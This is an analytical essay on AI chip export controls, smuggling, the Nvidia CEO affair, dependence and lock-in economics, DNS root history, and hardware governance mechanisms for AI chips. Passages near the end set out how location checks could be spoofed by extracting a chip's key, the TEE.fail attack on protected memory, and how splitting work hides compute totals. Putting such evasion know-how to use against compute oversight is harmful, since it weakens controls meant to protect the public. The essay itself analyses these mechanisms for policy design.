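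In January 2025, the Biden administration took its last large step, issuing the "diffusion" rule to control AI chip exports worldwide. The rule would have let 18 close partners buy almost freely, capped sales to most other countries, and shut out China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal that May, two days before companies were due to comply, arguing that it burdened American firms and insulted friendly governments.

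Policy towards China then changed several times. In April 2025 the administration required licences for H20 exports, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration agreed to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much stronger H200, a decision listed in Reuters' *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). The government wanted 25 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

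The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, it has three main parts:

- A data centre needs a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, or owned by a parent there.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with American headquarters.
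- Chip factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that a processor from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

Operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The article reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

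### How many chips get through

Smugglers usually start with a legal sale. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald, who studies the trade at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

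Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers and journalists have estimated the number in different ways. Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year if the pace held. The two results are roughly consistent, which makes both slightly more credible.

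Criminal cases give a minimum. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, cites one alleged smuggling operation worth $2.5 billion. SemiAnalysis has a much higher total: more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, by AIAIAI.FYI's account. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, this comes to about a million chips:

$$\frac{1.5 \times 10^{9}\ \text{watts}}{1.5 \times 10^{3}\ \text{watts per chip}} = 10^{6}.$$

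That figure is a running total, not a yearly one, and newer chips draw more power, so the actual number of chips could be well below a million. Even so, it suggests that either smuggling grew quickly after 2024 or the earlier estimates were too low.

### Did the controls slow China down?

China's own output is uncertain too. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but he was defending the controls and had reason to give a low number. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. If these figures are roughly right, the number of smuggled chips was similar to the number Huawei made, and each smuggled chip was probably better.

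Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the total computing power in its dataset of large AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese companies have good reasons not to disclose their clusters. It also classifies computers by location, so chips that Chinese developers rent in Malaysia don't count towards China's share.

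The case that export controls slowed China rests mostly on the chipmaking machines it lacks and on what Chinese developers report. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, so SMIC has to make advanced chips with older equipment, which takes more steps and ruins more chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. These admissions are more persuasive than American officials' claims of success because they go against DeepSeek's own interests.

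The argument against the controls is that they gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on quality. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that his company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Beijing contributed to this by discouraging companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again. Huang wanted to sell more chips in China, which gave him a reason to stress the danger of substitution. But DeepSeek's V3 model is some independent evidence that scarcity encouraged efficiency. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours, far less than people expected for a model of that quality.

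China was funding domestic substitutes for foreign chip technology long before the 2022 export controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published self-sufficiency targets in 2015. The controls probably sped up a programme that would have continued anyway, especially where a Chinese product was already nearly good enough. They seem to have worked best for lithography machines, where no substitute was close. Chinese models have stayed near the frontier, so a shortage of chips has not kept China from building capable AI. The shortage may have limited how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, but nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls.

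### Rare earths and dependence in the other direction

China refines around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, days after President Trump announced steep tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it was short of magnets.

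In June, the two governments agreed that China would approve rare-earth exports faster and, in exchange, the United States would lift several restrictions. One was a control on chip-design software that the United States had imposed only weeks earlier and that officials had justified on security grounds.

China went further on 9 October, shortly after the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, as well as goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. China was using the logic of the foreign direct product rule against the United States, which had developed it. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, but after he met Xi Jinping on 30 October each side suspended its newest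 controls for a year, though China kept the licensing it had introduced in April.

Both sides also started working on substitutes. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New refineries and magnet factories, like new chip factories, take years to build. Until they open, the United States can't tighten chip controls without considering what its own car and weapons makers would lose.

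### The resignation at Nvidia

In November 2026 the weakest part of the system, its reliance on sellers to know their customers, became a public scandal involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Alice Huang became its managing director in 2023, according to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal*. She is not related to Jensen Huang, but in October 2025 the New York Times reported that the two had socialised and that federal investigators were looking into whether Megaspeed had sent advanced chips to China.

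A year later, on 29 October 2026, the newspaper reported that American intelligence agencies had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. According to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026), Huang admitted to employees on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and Nvidia's board opened an investigation while expressing confidence in him. The article says that three days later the Times reported a second relationship, with an executive who reported directly to him, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing to fire him. It says he resigned on 12 November and that Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement.

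The press reports therefore point to two causes, the suspected espionage and a relationship with a subordinate, and the second seems to have ended the board's support. No one has publicly shown that Huang broke export law. What is established, admitted and merely alleged differs from point to point:

- **Espionage.** US officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the claim "unsubstantiated". Jensen Huang has said he does not believe he gave her confidential information.
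- **Megaspeed.** The company denies sending chips to China. Singapore's authorities found too little evidence to charge Alice Huang with a crime, but suspected she had played down her role at the company and barred her from returning, as Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*.
- **Smuggling in general.** In 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, also quote a Justice Department official who said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

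Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, before that hearing and less than a week after its chair had said it did not intend to. The board cited input from "senior levels of the United States government" that he posed no security risk, and Nvidia's shares rose by about a third that day (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump said he had convinced the board. Nvidia's own investigation was still open. After four years at the centre of American export policy, the company had belatedly created a board committee on national security and export controls and begun looking for a chief compliance officer (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

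The affair is better evidence about incentives than about espionage. A bank that drops a sanctioned client usually loses little business, whereas China brought Nvidia $17 billion, or 13 per cent of its revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, most of it presumably from lawful sales. Nvidia also earns the same from a chip whether the buyer keeps it or smuggles it. Its defence depends on what it knew, so it gains little by questioning buyers closely. In a closed interview with House committees, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it stopped, according to a Republican summary quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

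Nvidia can fairly reply that it did more than the law required. BIS investigators asked for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, although BIS had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent a formal warning. If officials suspected Megaspeed as early as 2024, they left a private company to act without telling it what they suspected. The government also had mixed motives, because it had negotiated a share of the revenue from chips it was supposed to restrict.

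### One check at the border, or a control that lasts

Most chip controls apply only once, when an official approves or refuses a shipment. After that, the chip's owner can resell it, move it or rent it to anyone, and the only safeguards are paperwork and the threat of prosecution. When the senators asked Huang about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, he described the difficulty: "obviously they're not my customers."

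Renting chips abroad is a worse problem than smuggling in one respect, because the chips never have to enter China. A Chinese developer can train a model on computers in Malaysia that an exporter shipped there lawfully. The November 2026 rule addresses this by making the data centre's operator responsible for whom it serves. Control therefore continues after the initial export decision, but BIS still has to find out when a foreign operator lies about its tenants.

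Manufacturers could instead build the continuing control into the chip. Nvidia has introduced Fleet Intelligence, which helps verify where its chips are, and Congress has considered requiring location checks in the Chip Security Act. Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would accept Nvidia's technology. Their reluctance is understandable. Under a border control, a country can keep using chips it has already received if it later falls out with Washington. A control that lasts after the sale could take away that security, particularly if it can switch a chip off as well as locate it.

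## How dependence forms and when a control point can still be added

A country that buys chips with a built-in off switch takes a risk that grows over time. In the first year, it could return to its older chips at modest cost. Ten years later, its banks and hospitals may run on the new ones, and whoever holds the switch can demand much more from the country. How quickly this dependence grows determines when an overseer can still add a control point and how much the control point will achieve.

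### How users get stuck with one technology

The standard account of this process comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagined two technologies, A and B, that both improve as more people adopt them. Some people naturally prefer A and others B, and they arrive in random order. Someone who prefers A gets $a + r n_A$ from choosing it and $b + r n_B$ from choosing B. Here $a$ and $b$ are what the technologies are worth on their own, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, and $r$ is the benefit each earlier adopter adds. This person will choose B anyway once

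$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a-b}{r}.$$

Suppose people who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 6, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. They will choose B once it is more than 40 adopters ahead. From then on everybody chooses B, and its lead keeps growing. A lucky run of early customers can decide which technology wins, so the winner need not be the better one. A government that wants to revive A would have to pay each new adopter who prefers A at least 10 when B leads by 140, and 30 when it leads by 340. This is why Arthur found lock-in hard to undo with ordinary taxes and subsidies. Expectations can make lock-in worse, because people join the technology they think will win.

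*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge. A gauge is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. Companies also pursue lock-in on purpose. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, as saying, "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas."

Whoever holds a control point has power over the users who depend on it, even if those users chose well. A bank that uses the best AI service in the world still suffers if someone cuts it off. Critics think economists see lock-in too readily, and a critique on the legal site FindLaw reserves the term for cases where a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much. Otherwise, users are sensible to stay. That is a fair objection to claims that markets choose badly, but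 not to the claim that dependence gives the holder power.

AI has some of Arthur's increasing returns. More customers bring a developer more revenue for training the next model, and Cen and colleagues note that user data commonly flows back to improve models. But one person's chatbot doesn't become much more useful when a neighbour uses it too. SWIFT, by contrast, was worthless to a bank unless other banks had joined, so the pull towards a single hub is probably weaker in AI models than it was in payment messaging.

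### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described how lock-in makes it hard to regulate a technology. While a technology is young, society can easily change it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow".

Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many people cite the dilemma but ignore Collingridge's proposed response. He recommended technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than better forecasting. This usually means many small units, low fixed costs and several options kept open. He also listed warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Nuclear power and the American space shuttle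 had these signs.

Chip factories and the largest data centres have them too, but a hosted model's usage rules do not. If a provider's filter wrongly blocks cancer researchers, the provider can correct it the same day, whereas a mistake in a chip's circuits may last until the owner replaces the chip.

Waiting doesn't guarantee better knowledge either. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the tension between knowledge and control is more fundamental than Collingridge's account suggests, because his stressed the order of events. It cites a similar account by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that gives more weight to uncertainty. With AI, researchers may finish measuring the harms of one generation of models after most users have moved to the next.

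### The most a holder can demand

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, work out how much power dependence creates. In their model a dominant country, the hegemon, gives foreign firms a choice between meeting a demand and losing every input it controls. Let $V$ be a firm's profit with access, $V^o$ its profit after losing access and adjusting as well as it can, and $T$ the cost of meeting the demand. The firm agrees only if

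$$V - T \geq V^o, \quad\text{or}\quad T \leq V - V^o.$$

A firm's dependence on an AI service is $V - V^o$, the difference between what it earns with that service and what it would earn with the next best one. A bank that earns $100 million with one service and would earn $97 million with the next best will put up with up to $3 million of fees, paperwork and disclosure. This limit applies whether the overseer means well or is exploiting its position. Users will leave over an identity check if it burdens them more than leaving would.

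However, a firm considers only its own losses, and a holder can exploit this. In another paper, from June 2026, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger show that a hegemon can gain by pressing firms directly instead of their governments, because complying with a demand may hurt the firm much less than it benefits the hegemon. For example, an AI company ordered to hand over its customers' conversations may bear little of the harm itself.

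How large $V - V^o$ is depends on the substitutes. Economists often describe these with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily buyers shift between inputs when relative prices change. In the standard model with a constant $\sigma$ above 1, the lowest cost of a bundle of inputs is

$$P = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i^{1-\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}},$$

where $p_i$ is the price of input $i$ and $\alpha_i$ reflects its usefulness. Each input's share of spending equals its share of the sum in brackets. If a user loses inputs that made up a share $s$ of spending, the sum shrinks to $1-s$ times its old size, and the cost of the same output rises by a factor of

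$$(1-s)^{-\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}.$$

| Share of spending lost | Cost multiplied by, if σ = 2 (poor substitutes) | Cost multiplied by, if σ = 6 (good substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.58 |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for AI. The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve everyone at their old prices. This assumption would fail if a large cloud company closed while chips were scarce.

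The power to coerce rises steeply as the share of a market under one bloc's control nears 100 per cent. Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of about 1.78 for financial services and 6 for goods. At 1.78, losing 90 per cent of foreign financial services multiplies the cost of that part of a country's inputs by about 19, while losing 80 per cent multiplies it by about 8. The threat therefore falls by more than half if independent suppliers hold that extra tenth of the market. They conclude that a rival with a 10 per cent share could let a small or medium-sized economy resist much of the financial pressure that the United States and its allies can apply.

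The share of a company's spending at stake also depends on which suppliers can act together. A company that splits its cloud spending evenly between two American providers has 50 per cent at stake if one of them acts alone. If the US government can direct both, the company has 100 per cent at stake and no provider left to switch to.

This makes it hard to time the introduction of a control point. Users can easily tolerate exclusion from a service that accounts for a tenth of their spending. They can't if it accounts for nine tenths, but by then they have a lot to lose from any new control and will fight it. Those who hold a control point also become more resistant to limits on it. By the time negotiators wrote safeguards for SWIFT's data, the US Treasury had a working programme to defend. One way around this is to install the control point and write its limits while dependence is low, then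 let its force grow with use. Whether that works depends on how far ahead users look.

### Users who see coercion coming

In the model of Clayton and colleagues, governments anticipate the hegemon's demands and set their policies first. In the simplest version, each government subsidises a domestic alternative to the hegemon's service and bars its firms from using that service. Countries lose nothing by refusing the service, because the hegemon would have taken the whole gain from using it, and refusing keeps the domestic alternative strong. The hegemon ends up with no power, but everyone is worse off than if no country could coerce the others.

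Each departure also makes a shared network less useful to those who stay, which gives them more reason to leave. The three economists call this a "fragmentation doom loop". They acknowledge that complete fragmentation is an extreme result. It comes from a model with identical countries and a single hegemon, but their more general model predicts a drift in the same direction.

The hegemon does better if it can commit to taking only a small fraction of the value of access. Other countries then keep using its service, and both sides gain compared with the fragmented outcome. For AI, this suggests that strict limits on the holder of a control point also benefit the holder, because they help persuade others to accept the control point.

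Two of the model's assumptions call for caution. It assumes that everyone believes the promise, which is the main difficulty in practice, and that the holder wants money or political concessions. An overseer that only blocked attacks on power grids would ask almost nothing of most users, so they would have little reason to leave if they trusted it to stop there.

### The internet's address book

The domain name system is a control point that governments and engineers organised fairly early. It turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone file, at the top of the system, lists every top-level domain, such as .com or Brazil's .br, and the servers for each one. A computer looking for its first .br website gets the location of the .br servers from a root server, then looks up the site through them. If someone deleted .br from the file, .br websites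 would become unreachable by name as other computers' saved copies of the entry expired.

American authority over this file was a by-product of research funding. Jon Postel began keeping the list of names and addresses as a graduate student working on ARPANET, a Defense Department network, and continued for decades under government contracts. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement from an agency of the US Commerce Department, argued for changing this arrangement because more and more users lived abroad and wanted a say, companies were fighting over trademarks, and research agencies should not be running a commercial system. It rejected control by governments or United Nations bodies and proposed a private non-profit corporation.

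That corporation, ICANN, was formed later in 1998, when fewer than one person in twenty was online. NTIA gave 30 September 2000 as the "outside" date for the US government to withdraw, but the government stayed for another 16 years. In 2005, Commerce Department official Michael Gallagher announced that the government would keep its veto over changes to the root file despite its earlier pledges, Internet News reported in *U.S. To Keep Control of Internet DNS*.

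The United States used this power sparingly. No administration appears to have removed a hostile country from the root. When victims of terrorism asked American courts to give them the national domains of Iran, Syria and North Korea as compensation, ICANN opposed the request, according to SecurityWeek's *Country Web Domains Can’t be Seized*, and the courts rejected it. The government was not always so restrained. In August 2005, after complaints from conservative groups, Gallagher asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, and ICANN did not approve it until 2011.

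American officials also showed restraint only at the root of the domain name system. In 2021 the Justice Department obtained a court order to seize domain names used by Iranian-backed media and an Iraqi militia. The trade news site Domain Incite reported that the order apparently went to Verisign, the American company that runs .com, and that some of the sites soon reopened under new names. Officials used this narrow tool even though their targets could partly evade it, but they did not use their more drastic power over the root.

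Lawrence Strickling, who headed NTIA, explained why to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of The Honorable Lawrence E. Strickling* (Strickling, 2016). He described the agency's role as "largely clerical", checking that ICANN had followed its own procedures. But other governments cited the American contract when they argued for United Nations control, and in 2012, 89 countries backed a larger role for a UN agency. Strickling also quoted a warning that keeping the contract would encourage some governments to build national or regional internets.

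He was defending the handover to sceptical senators, so he had reason to make the power look small. But his account is plausible, because using the power could have weakened it. A dozen organisations ran the root servers, and some might have refused to load a file that left out a country. Other governments could have set up their own root. The United States kept its hub because it hardly used that power, much as Clayton and colleagues would predict.

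The government announced in 2014 that it would give up its oversight role, provided no government or intergovernmental body took its place. The replacement plan took two years, more than 26,000 working hours and 33,000 emails. It gave ICANN's community of companies, engineers and public-interest groups the power to reject budgets and dismiss the board. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal court in Texas refused to intervene (NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016)).

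Nearly everyone wants a single DNS root, because if two organisations gave out the same name, messages would go to the wrong place. AI oversight would lack this advantage, since someone refused by one AI provider has a strong reason to want another. The history of the root is good evidence that the holder of a control point can share authority early and eventually give it up, but weak evidence that users would stay with a hub whose purpose is to turn some of them away.

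### How dependent AI users are now

User numbers measure how many people a service reaches, not how much they depend on it. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, but someone who asks it for recipes could switch to Google's Gemini the same day.

Outages give further evidence of dependence. ChatGPT failed for much of 10 June 2025. On 20 October, a fault in Amazon's domain name records in Virginia disrupted British banks, the tax authority's website and AI services such as Perplexity. On 18 November, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects web traffic, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people. A business that kept one as a backup for the other would have found that both relied on Cloudflare. But outages are an imperfect test of dependence, because people who expect a service back by evening wait for it instead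 of switching.

Governments have been getting used to AI products at very low prices. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American federal agencies their products for $1 for a year, and Google followed at 47 cents. Clayton and colleagues show that a hegemon can gain by selling cheaply abroad, because low prices discourage buyers from developing alternatives. The AI companies' low prices could create the same dependence, even if the companies only wanted customers.

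In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses. Most agencies had to stop at once, but he allowed six months for those, such as the Defense Department, that had built the products into their work. Six months is a rough estimate of how long a demanding customer needs to switch, though Trump set the deadline and wanted the change made quickly.

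Many people in the industry would object that models are easy to swap, and some services do offer dozens of models through one interface. But in a 2025 survey of about 150 technical decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11 per cent had changed provider in the previous year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. Those who stayed may simply have been satisfied. The same research found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business use, so the market can shift quickly even when few existing customers switch.

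The model is often the easiest part of an AI system to replace. Companies make their documents searchable by having a model turn each passage into a list of numbers, and different models produce incompatible numbers, so switching models means reprocessing the whole archive. A company that has trained a hosted model on its own data usually can't take that version to another provider. Staff also adapt their instructions, tests and agents' permissions to one model's quirks. If a model reads hospital scans as part of a medical device, the manufacturer may need new regulatory clearance before changing the model.

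Cloud contracts add to dependence. Large customers often commit to several years of minimum spending in return for a discount, and they may pay a fee to move their data out. This helps explain why so few British cloud customers switch provider. From 12 January 2027, the European Union's Data Act will ban switching charges. That will help customers, but it will also give any single cloud company less control over a dangerous customer. A rule that binds every provider would then matter more, because customers couldn't avoid it by switching.

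Many buyers don't know how exposed they are. Haefner (2026) complains in *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency* that too many executives choose models without asking who ultimately controls them. Those who do ask may not find out, because public documents leave out private deals, a gap that Cen and colleagues warn affects their own map of the industry.

For most users, dependence on any one model still seems low, and dependence on a cloud provider is considerably higher. Agents will probably narrow the gap, because an agent with access to a company's payments, records and email is much harder to replace than a chatbot.

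### Building early without building badly

Late is not always too late. Say the world's AI computing power doubled every year and nobody retired an old chip. Chips sold since a new rule took effect would then account for a share of

$$1 - 2^{-t}$$

after $t$ years, or half after one year and seven eighths after three. A feature that manufacturers added to every new chip from 2027 could cover most of the world's computing power by 2030, although the older chips would remain available to anyone trying to avoid it. Growth doesn't help in the same way with habits, contracts and stored data, which pile up around whatever design came first.

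Someone who builds a control point early may also choose the wrong layer. For example, American export rules first targeted a chip's processing speed and its connections to other chips, and officials had to add memory later. An overseer who relied only on hosted models could no longer monitor anyone who switched to an open-weight model.

Even at the right layer, a poor design can persist after the reasons for it are gone. During the 1998 consultation, some people warned NTIA that companies running top-level domains could lock in their customers, because a name can't be moved from one domain to another. They thought creating new for-profit operators would be irreversible. NTIA saw merit on both sides and left the decision to ICANN. Verisign, which bought .com's operator, Network Solutions, in 2000, still runs the domain.

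Standards can become hard to change in the same way. Collingridge worried that a few experts could dominate a field. Genus and Stirling give the example of the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings produced a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities is also small. If a law made one of their current tests the condition for access, a mistake in that test could last for years.

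Adding a control point early also risks driving users away, because at that stage almost any burden exceeds what they would lose by leaving. People with something to hide, and people with good reason to fear whoever controls it, would probably leave first, so the overseer could end up with a detailed view of people who were never a danger.

Collingridge's advice to take small steps, keep fixed costs low, and give the people affected a say still seems sound. For AI, that favours starting with measures that providers can revise in software, such as incident reports, identity checks for the largest customers, and a rehearsed procedure for suspending one account without harming others. Designers could reserve permanent hardware features for narrow purposes that are already clear. The drawback of this caution is delay, because a new chip takes years to design and the stock of chips without the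 feature grows in the meantime.

Any early control point also needs a way to end. The government missed the deadline that NTIA had published in a policy statement, which by its own terms had no legal force. The American role finally ended when officials chose not to extend a contract and it ran out. A legislature could similarly make authority over an AI control point lapse unless legislators vote to renew it. Renewal can become routine, but the holder would still have to request it.

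## Location checks and usage limits built into AI chips

A feature built into an AI chip goes wherever the chip goes, whereas an export licence binds the people who sign it. Researchers have proposed five main kinds of built-in feature. The mildest, a location check, would only alert an overseer that a chip might be in the wrong place. A licence that the chip needs to keep working would let someone in another country stop the chip.

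*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the literature on 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. The table gives those ratings. "Near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without new fundamental research, and "needs research" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What someone checks | Who holds the key | Readiness |
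|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A random number from a trusted server | The chip's signature and how long the reply took | The chip signs, and its manufacturer vouches for the key | Near-term in software; needs research to resist tampering |
| Attestation | A random number and fingerprints of the chip's software | The signature, and whether the fingerprints are on an approved list | The chip signs, and its manufacturer vouches for the key | In commercial use for cloud security; needs research for oversight |
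| Metering | A running count of operations | The total against a declared or permitted amount | The chip signs the count, and a regulator sets any limit | Needs research |
| Connection limits | A list of chips it may link to at full speed | Whether a linked chip is on the list | The manufacturer, usually once | Speculative |
| Renewable licence | A signed file granting more time or operations | The file's signature and what remains of the grant | Whoever issues the licences | Needs research |

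### Timing a chip's reply

Suppose a company ships a thousand chips to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A trusted server in nearby Singapore sends one of them an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows that this particular chip answered after receiving the number. The server also times the round trip.

If the trip took time $t$ and the signal travelled at speed $v$, the distance $d$ to the chip is at most half of what the signal could have covered:

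$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of Singapore. A cautious overseer would allow for a radio relay by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. All of mainland China is farther away than that, so the chip isn't there.

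The calculation gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because indirect cable routes, router queues and the time the chip takes to sign all delay the reply. A chip 50 km away could easily take 10 milliseconds to reply. Using more servers would narrow the possible area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them, but that area may still cover several countries. The owner can also delay replies to make the chip look farther away than it is, but making it look closer would require a signal faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one could come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Johor.

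Location is harder to verify near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there could rule out a chip across the border only if the reply arrived within about a millisecond, and many honest data centres would fail that test.

The location check is only as reliable as the protection around the chip's key, because a smuggler's best attack is to steal that key. Anyone who extracted it could put it in a small computer in Singapore, which would answer the server promptly while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

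Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, whose study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is the most detailed on the method, estimated that several dozen servers for location checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years, according to Ansari. About 25 of the chips cost that much. They also thought that Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, already had the necessary protected area and signing key, so only software would need to be added.

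Nvidia has since built something close to this. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer the software first for its newer Blackwell chips and was studying options for older ones, including the H100's generation. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the tool, Fleet Intelligence, could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The software is optional for customers, so smugglers presumably would not install it.

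A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage, or behind a bank's firewall. If a million exported chips were in use and 1 per cent didn't respond for innocent reasons in a given month, officials would have 10,000 false leads. They would do better to look for patterns that justify a visit, such as a thousand chips that one new buyer imported together and that all stopped responding in the same week.

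### Checking what a chip runs and how much

Attestation uses the same kind of key to verify a chip's firmware, the low-level software that operates it. When an H100 starts up in its protected mode, it checks that Nvidia signed the firmware. On request, it signs a report containing cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and its settings. Changing a single line of code changes the fingerprint, so a verifier with a list of approved versions can detect altered firmware.

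Cloud customers already use this to make sure the company renting them the computer can't read their data. An overseer would use it to check on the customer instead. For example, a developer could prove that it had run a required safety test on a model without handing the model over.

A fingerprint identifies a program but not its data, and the same program can train a model on protein structures or on stolen passwords. To tell which, the overseer would also need fingerprints of the data and some reason to believe they matched what the developer had declared. Ansari cites Lennart Heim and colleagues' judgement that providers currently can't verify workloads in such detail without looking at the customer's code or data. Scale has been another obstacle, because the H100's protection was designed mainly for one processor at a time. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin system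 would protect a rack of 72 processors together. That narrows the gap, but the largest training runs fill many racks.

The more serious weakness is physical. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to read secrets from the protected memory of Intel and AMD server processors. In some cases they obtained attestation keys, which they used to undermine the guarantees of Nvidia's system too. Chipmakers had mostly treated attacks by someone holding the hardware as out of scope, which is reasonable if a reputable cloud company owns the building, but in oversight the owner is the one under suspicion.

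Metering would count the operations a chip performs. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and regulators currently rely on developers to report the figure. An H100 peaks at about $10^{15}$ sixteen-bit operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, it performs about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ a day, and reaching the threshold takes

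$$\frac{10^{25}}{3.5 \times 10^{19}} \approx 290{,}000\ \text{chip-days},$$

or about 3,000 chips working for three months. No single chip's meter would show anything unusual. Somebody would have to add up thousands of readings and know that the chips had all worked on the same model, and a developer could confuse the total by spreading the work among several companies. A chip that answers customers' questions also runs up its count just like one in training.

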